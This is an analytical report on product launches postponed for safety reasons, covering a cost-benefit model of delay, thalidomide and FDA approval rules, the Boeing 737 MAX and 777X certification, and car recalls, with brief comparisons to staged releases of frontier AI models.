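# Product launches postponed for safety, what caused the delays, and whether the same causes act on frontier AI

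## What counts as postponing a launch for safety

A safety postponement occurs when a company could sell a product but, because the product might do harm, sells it later, to fewer people or not at all. For example, Merck took the painkiller Vioxx off the market in 2004, and Microsoft held back Recall, a Windows feature that saves images of the user's screen, in 2024. Economists and lawyers have long studied the incentives behind such decisions, which now also face companies that build frontier AI models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a responsible developer must be willing to delay a release until it has good evidence that the system is safe, and that competition gives each developer a reason to hurry.

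The definition covers harm to anyone, customers or not, and includes delays that regulators imposed as well as those companies chose. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list kept by the research group AI Impacts, uses a narrower rule for its main category. It includes only cases where someone had a strong incentive to pursue a technology but gave it up over harm that would not soon fall on the decision-maker. That rule would exclude a car maker that stops selling a model for fear of lawsuits. This report includes such cases because fear of lawsuits may be one of the things that make companies wait.

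### Four forms

In a hold before sale, a company finishes a product but does not start selling it. In a staged release, it gives the product to a small, chosen group and widens access later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) treats GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in steps during 2019, as the standard example. A pause after launch stops sales or operation for a time, as when the robotaxi company Cruise took its driverless cars off American roads in 2023. A withdrawal, like Merck's, ends sales permanently.

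A hold costs a company only future sales, and outsiders may never learn of it. When a company pauses or withdraws a product, it lets down customers who already rely on it and publicly admits that something was wrong.

Companies do not always describe their delays accurately. *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, spoke of having held the model Mythos back for four months. But selected partners already had early access to a preview, which they used to find flaws in software, so "staged release" is the better name.

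### Testing a claimed case

Launches are often late for ordinary reasons, and a company loses little by blaming caution, so it makes sense to ask whether the product was otherwise ready to sell. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends a drug maker a refuse-to-file letter when its application for a new drug is too incomplete to review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined 103 of these letters from 2008 to 2017 and found that 84.5% of the stated reasons concerned scientific deficiencies. For 37 of the 98 applications involved, the company had still not resubmitted after a median of about six years. Such a company can blame the regulator for the delay, but it had not finished its own work. Medicines are subject to approval before sale, a rule that a product may not be sold until an authority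 approves it. A medicine therefore has to count as ready once its maker has done its part, because otherwise no delay by a regulator could count as a postponement for safety.

It also matters whether safety was the real reason for a delay or a cover for a product that did not work. Clinical trials give a rough idea of how often safety is the reason. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* classified 28,561 stopped trials by the explanation on the public register. About 37% had recruited too few patients, 7.6% had disappointing results, and 3.4% stopped over safety or side effects. *Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov* looked more closely at 367 terminated trials in Germany and California. It found that 15 had stopped on evidence of harm, 37 gave no reason, and a few gave a vague one such as "protocol modification".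 If all we know is that a company has dropped a drug trial, poor recruitment is a much more likely reason than safety.

Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* (2026) raised the concern that large AI developers could use talk of safety to entrench themselves and shut out smaller competitors, though it suggested that informal coordination among them might be the best option for a time. European medicines law addresses doubts about motive by requiring companies to explain their decisions. Under *Directive 2012/26/EU* (2012), a company that stops marketing a medicine must tell the authorities why, so that a voluntary exit does not leave a risk unexamined in other member states. The European Medicines Agency's *Notifying a change of marketing status* adds that the company should specify whether the decision was purely commercial or had to do with quality, efficacy or safety.

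The hardest thing to establish is whether the delay would have happened without the supposed cause. Suppose a newspaper attacks a new feature on Monday and the company postpones it on Friday. If engineers had already found a fault that would have kept the feature back, the attack changed the announcement but not the launch date. Dated internal documents help to establish this, and so does comparison with a rival that faced the same critics and launched anyway. Sometimes either of two causes would have been enough. A drug that faces both a regulator's order and a wave of lawsuits might have come off the market with either one missing, and it is then reasonable to count both as causes.

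### The waiting condition

Profit alone can be enough to make a company wait. Let p0 be the chance of a serious failure if the company ships now, and p1 the lower chance if it ships later. H is the harm that a failure would do to others, and λ (lambda) is the share of H that the company would end up paying. R is the company's own loss of trust and sales after a failure. C is the cost of waiting, including ground lost to rivals. Shipping now costs the company p0(λH + R) on average. Waiting costs p1(λH + R) + C. Waiting is therefore the cheaper choice when

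(p0 − p1)(λH + R) > C

The left side is what the delay is worth to the company. Suppose a product has a 5% chance of serious failure today and would have a 1% chance after further tests, which would delay the launch at a cost of $50 million. A failure would do $2 billion of harm. The company would pay a tenth of that and lose another $500 million in trust and sales, for a total of $700 million. The delay cuts the risk by four percentage points, so it is worth 4% of $700 million, or $28 million, to the company. That is less than the $50 million cost, so the company ships without the tests.

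| Change to the example | Waiting is worth | Waiting costs | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 0.1, R = $500m) | $28m | $50m | ships |
| Courts make it pay half the harm (λ = 0.5) | $60m | $50m | waits |
| Criticism raises its own loss (R = $1.1bn) | $52m | $50m | waits |
| λ = 0.5, but a rival is about to launch (C = $75m) | $60m | $75m | ships |
| It counts all the harm (λ = 1) | $100m | $50m | waits |

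When all the harm is counted, the delay is worth twice its cost. So in the starting case, a company that calculates correctly launches the product even though society as a whole would be better off if it launched a few months later. Some of R is business that would move to competitors, which is no loss to society, but removing R entirely still leaves $80 million.

The best evidence on the size of C, the cost of delay, comes from drug development. *Quantifying the Value of a Day of Delay in Drug Development* (Smith, DiMasi and Getz, 2025) estimates that an average day of delay costs about $800,000 in lost sales plus $40,000 in trial costs, so a two-month delay costs roughly $50 million. The real cost is lower, because sales are not profit. The drug industry had long used a figure of $4 million to $5 million a day, which Smith, DiMasi and Getz trace to estimates from 1993. Managers who believed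 that figure overestimated the cost of every delay by a factor of at least five.

Each cause of delay acts on a different part of the inequality. Liability, the duty to pay for harm done, raises λ, but only up to a point. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that a company treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets. Its example is a utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. For a $2 billion accident, the utility's λ cannot exceed 0.05. Insurance can fix this if the premium depends on the company's precautions, but a company with few assets has little reason to buy cover for losses it would never have paid.

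R rises when a company is criticized or when customers learn that its product is dangerous. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argued that for widely sold goods, this pressure and regulation are strong enough that liability often adds little. They noted that studies of the few such products examined had found no measurable gain in safety from liability. They made an exception for harm to people who are not customers. Fishermen whose waters an oil company pollutes, for example, cannot punish it by buying elsewhere. When most of H falls on such people, R may stay small even after a very bad accident, and nearly all the pressure on the company has to come through λ.

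Competition raises C, but how much depends on whether being first is an advantage. Askell and colleagues describe advantages on both sides. Early entrants can win customers who find it hard to switch, and they get first access to scarce staff and hardware. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some business scholars think late entry is more often the better position. Where they are right, C is small and a company loses little by delaying for safety.

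A veto holder, meaning a person or body whose refusal stops a launch unless someone openly overrules it, changes who does the weighing but none of the numbers. A safety engineer or an outside doctor who earns nothing from the sale may count the whole of H and give little weight to C. Requiring approval before sale goes further by taking the choice away from the company. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists considerations that bear on choosing regulation over liability, including the chance that the injurer could not pay in full and the chance that nobody would sue. Both of these chances push λ towards zero.

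The inequality assumes a company that cares only about money. Askell and colleagues called this a worst case, because people run companies and their other motives mostly favour caution. The inequality also holds C and R fixed, while in a real market each company's choice alters the other's. *I Don't "Recall"* (2022) models two companies that choose between testing a new product and rushing it out. Competition can lead both to skip the tests even though both would have earned more by committing to them. In the same model, harsher penalties don't always slow companies down. When a recall (taking back or repairing products that customers already have) could bankrupt a rival, a costlier recall can make companies more willing to rush.

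Staged release changes the calculation again, because the chosen users can reduce the danger while everyone else waits. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models an AI developer whose new model helps both the people who patch software and the people who attack it. The developer can publish at once, withhold the model from everyone, or give it to defenders some weeks early, and each week of delay has a fixed cost. Giving defenders a head start worked best. The best head start was 24 weeks in the main case, and it shrank as the weekly cost rose. The 24 weeks are only an illustration, because the researchers picked the weekly cost from a range in which a limited head start is the best option. Their developer also counts the defenders' losses in full, which amounts to setting λ at 1. A company that expected to pay for less of the damage would choose a shorter head start.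 *Who Does Withholding Delay?* adds that the value of the head start depends on whether attackers can get an equivalent model from someone else. If they can, p1 is hardly lower than p0.

### A skewed sample

The documented cases are probably an undercount and not a representative sample. A company that shelves a product before announcing it has no reason to disclose the decision, and a successful delay leaves no accident to investigate. Matthijs Maas made this point in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) about whole technologies that governments and companies gave up, such as nuclear-powered aircraft. Later observers also tend to mistake a deliberate choice to give up a technology for proof that it would never have worked.

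Part of the gap can be measured in drug regulation, because the FDA keeps its letters whether or not the company mentions them. Drug makers announce about 88% of the new-drug applications they submit, but Chahal and colleagues found that companies disclosed only 16 of 103 refuse-to-file letters and 35 of the 644 reasons in them. By July 2019, 66 of the letters had not become public. Companies with shares on American exchanges disclosed 14 of their 42 letters, while private companies disclosed one of 35. A collection of cases built from press reports will therefore overrepresent listed companies, regardless of how often private companies postpone launches.

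Companies disclose selectively, if at all. A 2015 study by FDA researchers compared the agency's rejection letters with the companies' press releases. The releases matched 93 of the 687 statements in the letters, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Seven letters recorded higher death rates among treated patients, but only one company mentioned this in its press release. The FDA has since begun publishing rejection letters, so drug delays should be better documented than those in most fields.

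Other delays become public because they make the company look good. According to Constantin, Amodei cited the four months with Mythos while defending Anthropic's conduct in the AI race. Such a delay can be genuine, but a developer that held a model back because it was embarrassing would not mention the delay. Formal orders and withdrawals also leave more documents than an engineer's successful objection in a meeting, so regulators probably look more important in the record than they were, and internal vetoes less important. Few people write about launches that went ahead without problems despite complaints from critics or concerns from lawyers. Without those cases, a list of delays can show how a cause stops a launch but not how often it does.

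## Approval before sale for medicines and aircraft

When a product needs approval before sale, the waiting condition no longer decides when it is released. Medicines and airliners have needed such approval for decades. In that time, regulators famously succeeded when they refused to approve thalidomide in the United States, and famously failed when they certified the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Thalidomide and the 60-day clock

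In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of an antibacterial drug without testing the solvent, a chemical used in antifreeze, and 107 people died. The US Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made companies file evidence of safety with the FDA before selling a new drug. If the FDA didn't object within 60 days, the company could start selling. Smithsonian magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of ‘Thalidomide Babies’* reports that Frances Kelsey, who joined the FDA as a medical reviewer in 1960, recalled a drug going on sale this way at least once.

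On 12 September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States under the name Kevadon. The German firm Grünenthal had sold the drug without a prescription since 1957, and West Germans were taking a million doses a day. Doctors abroad also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. The FDA saw the application as routine and gave it to its newest medical officer, Frances Oldham Kelsey, who had been there for a month (Warsh, 2018, *Frances Oldham Kelsey, Thalidomide and the Quest for Good Science*).

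Kelsey thought the file was too good to be true. It relied on doctors' testimonials instead of clinical data and made the odd claim that thalidomide had no lethal dose. She told Merrell that the evidence was insufficient. Under the 1938 law, this halted the 60-day review period, and a new one began only when the company sent more material. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* reports that she did this four times. In February 1961 she read a letter in the British Medical Journal about nerve damage in the hands and feet of patients taking thalidomide. She suspected that Merrell had known about this, and in May she wrote to the company that "the burden of proof that the drug is safe ... lies with the applicant". She also asked for proof that the drug would not harm a fetus. In wartime research on malaria drugs, she had found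 that rabbit embryos could not break down quinine at all.

Merrell had five tons of thalidomide in American warehouses. Its representatives telephoned up to three times a week, visited Kelsey and her superiors, and complained that her letter was "somewhat libelous". Her boss, Ralph Smith, told them the agency backed her. The company proposed a warning label to address the risks and pressed again for approval in September 1961. Two months later, doctors in Germany and Australia traced a wave of babies born with missing or malformed limbs to thalidomide. Merrell withdrew its application in April 1962.

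About 8,000 children worldwide were born with deformities caused by thalidomide, and thousands more probably died before birth. In the United States, the FDA identified 17 cases. Ten of these involved drugs supplied by Merrell, which had given thalidomide to more than 1,200 doctors for investigational use while it waited for approval. The doctors gave it to 15,000 to 20,000 patients, including over 600 pregnant women. The 1938 law required evidence before a drug could be sold but barely regulated testing.

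Few cases show as clearly what would have happened without the supposed cause. Thalidomide was on sale in dozens of countries, on much the same evidence, while one FDA official, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the market in the United States. But the American rule needed luck to work. The first 60 days ran out in November 1960, a year before anyone had publicly connected the drug with birth defects. A reviewer with a backlog could have let the date pass, but Kelsey had none because Kevadon, as the drug was to be called in the United States, was only her second application. By her account, many of the FDA's medical reviewers were part-time, underpaid and sympathetic to the industry.

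Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, refused to approve thalidomide because Merrell had not shown that it was safe. She did not know at the time what it did to embryos. If the FDA had been required to prove harm, her only evidence for most of 1961 would have been some reports of numbness in patients' fingers.

The Washington Post told Kelsey's story in July 1962, after an aide to Senator Estes Kefauver leaked it. Kefauver's bill on drug regulation had stalled in Congress, but both houses now passed it unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it that October. From then on, the FDA had to approve a new drug before a company could sell it, so the drug stayed off the market if the agency missed its review deadline. Companies also had to prove that a drug worked, using "adequate and well-controlled studies", and to get informed consent from trial subjects. Merrell's samples had reached patients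 because the FDA lacked control over drug testing. The law gave it that control, and the agency put Kelsey in charge of the new branch that oversaw testing.

### From the first trial to the refusal letter

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States now files an investigational new drug application, which sets out its laboratory and animal results and its plan for the trial. The FDA has 30 days to review it. If the agency does not object, the trial may begin, so the old default still applies at this step. To stop the trial, the FDA has to impose a clinical hold, an order that prevents a study from starting or continuing. A hold can cover the whole study or only part of it, such as the highest dose. It stays in place until the company has answered the FDA's objections to the agency's satisfaction.

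Holds are uncommon. Lapteva and Pariser (2016), two FDA physicians, examined about 1,400 initial applications from the 2013 fiscal year and found that the FDA put roughly 9% of them on hold. That rate leaves out holds on trials already under way, which the FDA can order at any point if a serious side effect turns up. It also leaves out changes that companies make to their plans after an informal warning, which, like the shelved products in the previous section, leave no public record.

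Trials then take five to ten years, and about nine in ten drugs that enter them are never approved. If a drug gets through trials, the company files an application to sell it, which can run to 100,000 pages. The FDA can refuse to file an incomplete application, as it did in the letters Chahal and colleagues studied. Otherwise it reviews the evidence and either approves the drug for particular doses and conditions or sends a complete response letter listing the problems and possible fixes. The company can fix the problems and apply again.

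The FDA often refuses new drugs on the first attempt. Sacks and colleagues (2014), another FDA group, followed 302 applications for entirely new drugs between 2000 and 2012. The agency approved half of them the first time and nearly three-quarters eventually. The 71 drugs approved after a refusal reached the market a median of 435 days late. Smith, DiMasi and Getz estimated that an average drug loses $800,000 in sales for each day of delay, which comes to about $350 million over 435 days. Just over half of the 151 refused applications had safety deficiencies, and many also had weak evidence that the drug worked. A refusal letter is therefore much better evidence of a safety postponement than a stopped trial, though still far from conclusive.

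### Approvals made in a hurry

Under the 1962 law, a drug could no longer reach the market because nobody had read its application, but reviewers still faced time pressure. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. The targets are now ten months for a standard drug and six for a priority drug. A drug does not go on sale if the FDA misses its target, but missing it is embarrassing for the agency, which must regularly ask Congress to renew the fees.

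*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched up in the weeks before the FDA's review deadlines once the fee law took effect. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of acquiring a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious. These estimates are rough. Few drugs are withdrawn, so the true figure for withdrawals could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to 28. Vioxx was one of the drugs approved close to its deadline.

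The FDA disputed the result at once. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the agency said that its own database of approval times differed from Carpenter's. CTV News reported that in the FDA's figures, drugs approved shortly before a deadline had also been withdrawn somewhat more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Janet Woodcock, then head of the agency's drug division, said that "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready". Carpenter's group rechecked its numbers and stood by them. With so few withdrawals, reclassifying a handful of drugs could make a significant result insignificant, so the two sides' numbers were closer than their statements suggested. The disagreement mostly affects the estimated size of the effect. Psychiatric Times quotes the researchers as saying that "relying more on staffing and less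 on deadlines" would keep reviews as efficient without the added risk.

A later study, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020), used calendar dates instead of the disputed deadline dates. It covered 3,312 American approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December had 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% elsewhere, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly across months. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month. They rose before Thanksgiving in the United States but not abroad, and before the Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the West.

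No regulator in the sample had a formal year-end quota, and the FDA's reporting year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues concluded that officials were finishing pending work before a holiday. In support of this, there were especially many December approvals in years when the total had been low until then, and drugs approved in those Decembers had even more adverse effects. *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*, a press summary in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that drugs approved at the end of the year had about twice the usual number of adverse effects.

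Cohen and colleagues found little sign that drugs approved in December were riskier to begin with, or that companies timed their applications to catch tired reviewers. The safety difference remained when they compared drugs for the same kinds of disease, with similar markets and the same review status, and December drugs were no more novel than others. A company aiming for a December approval would have to apply in February for a standard review or in June for a priority one, and applications did not surge in either month. The researchers could not see when regulators rejected drugs, so they could not tell whether reviewers were overwhelmed in December or wanted a better annual total.

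The safety data are weaker than the data on approval dates. They come from reports that doctors, patients and manufacturers chose to send in, and widely used drugs get more reports simply because more people take them. Cohen and colleagues estimated that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but called this a back-of-the-envelope figure. They also warned that they had measured only harm, and that if regulators are usually too cautious, a hasty December approval might do more good than a careful refusal. They thought this would still be a bad reason to relax the standard only at the end of the year, and suggested spreading approvals out or reviewing drugs approved in busy periods a second time before final clearance.

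### The patients who wait

Some critics think regulators are too cautious. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the 1962 law had done more harm than good. The number of new drugs a year had fallen from more than 40 before the law to about 16 after it. Peltzman used the size of the drug market to estimate how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed the whole fall to regulation. He also tried to measure what patients had gained. If companies had been selling many useless drugs before 1962, doctors should have stopped prescribing them as they learned the drugs didn't work, but he found little sign of this. He estimated that the law's net cost to consumers equaled several percent of their total spending on drugs.

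William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain in the 1960s and early 1970s and found far more medicines available only to British patients than only to American ones. People began to call this a "drug lag". Critics argued that it would persist because an official who approves another thalidomide will face Congress, while the people who die waiting for a good drug never learn that it would have saved them.

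This criticism deserves weight because the waiting condition counts these people only through the company's lost sales. A drug that would have saved thousands of lives might earn a modest sum, in which case the delay harms society much more than C reflects.

But Peltzman's estimate has problems with both the harms and the benefits it attributes to the law. New drugs also became scarcer in countries that had not passed the American law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared how many new drugs companies got for their research money in the United States and in Britain. They found a steep decline in both, though the American one was roughly twice as large, so regulation probably explains only part of the fall. On the benefit side, the 1962 law also made the FDA review drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 it had finished with 3,443 products and judged 1,051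 ineffective, which suggests that doctors had been much slower to abandon useless drugs than Peltzman's method assumed.

The lag has since reversed. Downing and colleagues (2012) found that from 2001 to 2010 the FDA reviewed drugs faster than its European and Canadian counterparts. Of the drugs that both the FDA and the European regulator approved, nearly two-thirds reached Americans first. User fees and deadlines were a large part of the reason, so the policy that Carpenter's group criticised was also the main response to Peltzman's criticism. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster reviews under the fee laws had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000.

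Those totals suggest that the FDA was right to speed up, even though it was found to have made some decisions badly. More reviewers could bring a good drug to market sooner without a December rush. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) argued that one standard of proof is unlikely to suit every disease. They calculated that the FDA's usual threshold was too strict for deadly illnesses with few treatments, such as pancreatic cancer, and somewhat too lenient for milder ones.

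### The type certificate and delegated checks

An airliner needs a type certificate for its design, then a production certificate for the factory and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft built there. To get the type certificate, the maker first agrees with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on which safety rules apply and how it will show that the design meets each of them, through analysis, ground tests and flights. A maker that changes an existing design can ask for an amended type certificate, and it may keep some of the older rules for the parts it hasn't changed much. Boeing has used this route for the 737 since the 1960s.

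The FAA doesn't carry out most of these checks. It has too few engineers, and the people who best understand a new wing are usually those who designed it, so for decades the agency has appointed employees of the manufacturers to approve work on its behalf. Until the 2000s these engineers dealt directly with FAA staff. Under the system that followed, called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA authorises the company, and the company selects and manages the engineers. They are supposed to judge a design as the FAA would, but the company that wants to sell it pays and promotes them.

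Delegation has a good record over most of its history, and flying became steadily safer during the decades when the FAA relied on it. The agency can review any item itself, but it often learns from the manufacturer which items matter.

### The 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul jet with engines that burned about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft to replace the 737. In July 2011 American Airlines, which had long bought its new jets only from Boeing, ordered 260 from Airbus and 200 from Boeing. A few weeks later Boeing dropped that plan and launched the 737 MAX, an old design with new engines. An all-new jet would have reached airlines years after the A320neo. The American order made C in the waiting condition very large.

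The MAX also had to be cheap for airlines to adopt, so Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to need as little retraining as possible. It promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator sessions. The new engines were larger and sat further forward, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down so that the aircraft handled like its predecessors.

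MCAS took its readings from a single sensor on the nose, although the aircraft had two. During testing, Boeing greatly increased how far the software could move the tail, and many of the FAA officials involved in the certification never learned of the change. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group that set training requirements. The group then removed MCAS from its report, so the system did not appear in pilots' manuals. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within about four seconds. According to the House Transportation Committee's 2020 investigation, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a 2012 simulator session and considered the result catastrophic.

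The FAA had delegated much of this work. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the agency initially kept most of the MAX's certification plans but had delegated 79 of 91 to Boeing by the end of the programme. In a 2016 Boeing survey of the engineers who approved designs on the FAA's behalf, 39% of respondents reported what they saw as undue pressure.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air MAX 8 set off MCAS repeatedly until the aircraft dived into the sea off Indonesia. The same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, the European Union followed, and the United States was among the last countries to act, on 13 March. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after 20 months. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both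 sensors and to act only once, and pilots had to train in a simulator for a failure.

The disaster cost Boeing more than $20 billion in compensation, production costs and fines, many times what a few more months of work on MCAS would have cost. So Boeing had a financial reason to wait, but it greatly underestimated p0, the chance of failure. The approval process should have supplied an independent estimate, but it relied on Boeing's.

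In November 2019 the FAA told Boeing that FAA inspectors would issue the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX, a task the agency had previously left to the company. They did so until September 2025, when the FAA and Boeing began issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. Congress rewrote the rules for certifying new designs at the end of 2020. The FAA must now approve each engineer a company selects to certify designs on the agency's behalf, and it may not delegate certification of a safety-critical feature until it has reviewed the company's underlying assumptions about that feature.

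### The 737-7 and the 777X

The new regime's first big test was the smallest MAX, the 737-7. The MAX's engine anti-ice system heats the air inlet. Boeing discovered that if pilots left it on in dry air for more than about five minutes, the inlet could overheat and break apart, and pieces might hit the cabin. The MAX 8 and 9, which the FAA had already approved, kept flying with pilots instructed to turn the system off in time. The 737-7 still lacked a certificate and did not meet the rule. Late in 2023 Boeing asked the FAA to exempt the plane until the end of May 2026 while the company designed a permanent fix.

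On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight, because workers at Boeing's factory had left out the bolts that held it. The panel had nothing to do with the engines, but senators who were already uneasy about the exemption now opposed it openly. Boeing withdrew the request on 29 January, before the FAA had ruled. The agency might otherwise have granted the exemption, in which case public anger caused this postponement more than the approval rule did. But critics could press Boeing to withdraw the request only because the rule required it to ask for permission.

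The FAA certified the 737-7 on 3 August 2026. The FAA (2026) said it had carried out or directly reviewed the work on flight controls, crew alerts and other critical areas itself. It required changes to the flight-control software and the alerting system, as well as a new anti-ice system. Aero Corner's *FAA Certifies the Boeing 737 MAX 7 After Seven Years of Delays* attributes the length of the wait to the anti-ice redesign. Boeing had flown the aircraft for 686 hours on 441 test flights, according to its *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026). The certificate came about two months after the exemption would have expired. With the exemption, airlines could have flown the 737-7 with the unsafe inlet for up to two years, relying on pilots to remember a switch, as they did on the MAX 8 and 9.

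The FAA certified the 737-10, the largest version of the 737 MAX, in October 2026. Airlines should get the first ones in 2027, according to *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10* (Vasile, 2026).

The 777X, a large long-haul jet, has been delayed the longest and has yet to be delivered. Boeing launched it in November 2013, and the magazine Airways gives December 2019 as the original date for the first delivery. One Mile at Time's *Boeing 777X Deliveries Delayed Again, As Certification Issues Drag On Into 2027* lists the reasons: engines that wore out too soon, a door that blew off during a stress test, the aftermath of the MAX crashes and a strike in 2024. Several of these caused ordinary lateness in the previous section's terms, because a company whose engines don't last has no finished product to hold back.

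The approval rule had a clearer effect in May 2021, when the FAA refused in writing to let Boeing start the test flights that count towards certification. It said the design data were not mature enough, and pointed to a test flight in December 2020 on which the nose had moved without any command from the pilots. Boeing did not get permission to start until July 2024. In 2021 the FAA was still dealing with the consequences of having trusted Boeing too much, and a less cautious FAA might well have let the flights begin that year.

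The test fleet had flown more than 4,800 hours by July 2026, according to Boeing's *Seventh 777-9 completes first flight* (2026). In September the chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said that some tests might slip into 2027 because the FAA had not yet certified the engines, whose seals had worn too quickly. *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X*, published by airliners.de, reported his remarks and added that Boeing still planned to deliver the first aircraft in 2027. In October Emirates, the largest customer, had hoped to receive its first two or three by May or June 2027, but in November its president, Tim Clark, told reporters to expect them towards the end of that year, according to *Emirates erwartet erste 777X erst Ende 2027 und entscheidet bald über 787*. Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?*, also from November, described certification as heading for another delay.

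| Aircraft | First delivery originally planned | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 737-7 | 2019 | FAA certified it on 3 August 2026 |
| 737-10 | 2020 | FAA certified it in October 2026; deliveries expected in 2027 |
| 777-9 (first 777X model) | December 2019 | Awaiting certificate; Boeing plans first delivery in 2027 |

Boeing has taken more than $15 billion in charges on the 777X, or over $2 billion for each year of delay, and ARY News' *Boeing gets nod to start next phase of 777X certification trials* notes that the wait gave Airbus an opening for its competing A350. Lufthansa is keeping its old four-engined A340s in service until the summer of 2027 because the new aircraft are late, according to ch-aviation's *Lufthansa keeps A340s longer as B777-9 delays extend to 2Q27*. This resembles the drug lag but is much milder, since the old jets are safe and only burn more fuel.

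### Why some approval rules hold

A company facing costs like these would ship early if it could. Whether it can depends a lot on what happens when the regulator does nothing. Boeing has not delivered a 777X and cannot until the FAA certifies it, however long that takes. In 1960 the FDA had to act within 60 days, again and again, to keep Merrell's five tons in the warehouse.

Once a regulator has approved a product, inaction again favours the company, because the product stays in use. A few weeks after the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned airlines about the faulty sensor readings and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. The FAA would surely not have certified the MAX if it had had this estimate in 2016. It already had the power to ground the MAX, but it was not willing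 to stop airlines using an aircraft already in service until after the second crash.

The burden of proof matters as much as the default, and the company has to meet it before someone who can refuse approval. Kelsey could refuse thalidomide without evidence that it harmed embryos, because Merrell had not shown that it was safe for them. Boeing formally carried the same burden with the MAX, but its own employees accepted much of the proof, which came from colleagues who wanted the aircraft to sell. A refusal such as the FAA's 2021 letter is also worth more than a long list of required tests, because a maker can complete every test on the list without running the one its product would have failed.

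Competition weakens an approval rule less when rivals have to meet the same one. The A320neo also needed a certificate, so Boeing could not gain on Airbus by skipping certification. Instead, it saved time by amending the certificate for its 50-year-old 737 design, which let it follow older crew-alert rules than an entirely new jet would have had to meet. A 2020 law required any new aircraft certified after December 2022 to have a modern alerting system. When the 737-7 and 737-10 missed that deadline, Congress lifted it for them on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements.

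The rule also has to be nearly the same across borders. For years other countries had mostly accepted the FAA's certification of American aircraft. After the MAX crashes, the European regulator insisted on its own review of the design and let the aircraft return two months later than the FAA did. Merrell had tried to benefit from laxer rules abroad. It regarded American approval as a formality because so many governments already allowed the drug, but most of them had never asked for the evidence Kelsey wanted.

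## Orders to stop selling after launch

Car makers in the United States can launch a new model without government approval, so regulators usually act after the cars are on the road. Like the FAA after the first 737 MAX crash, they are dealing with a product that stays in use until someone stops it.

### Self-certification

US carmakers self-certify their vehicles, declaring on a label fixed to each one that it meets federal safety standards. The statute, reprinted in OpenJurist's *49 USC 30115*, forbids a company to certify a car if reasonable care would have shown that the certificate was false. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, tests some models after they go on sale, but no car has to pass a government test before sale. NHTSA has confirmed that companies don't have to design their cars so that the agency can run its tests on them.

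Many dangerous faults don't violate any particular standard, so the law also requires a company that finds a safety defect to report it within five working days and recall the cars. If the company won't, NHTSA can investigate, hear its objections and order a recall, which the company can challenge in court.

Under the recall statute, as published by govinfo, the maker must choose to repair the car, replace it or refund its price less depreciation. Owners lose the right to a free remedy after 15 years. Once the maker has notified its dealers of a defect, they may still advertise the new cars in stock, but they may not hand one over until they have fixed it. This halt is called a stop-sale. If no repair exists yet, sales of the affected cars stop. Rental companies have 24 hours to comply, or 48 if the recall covers more than 5,000 of their cars. The stop-sale rule does not cover used cars at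 dealers. A study for NADA, the dealers' association, estimated how far trade-in values would fall if Congress extended the rule to them.

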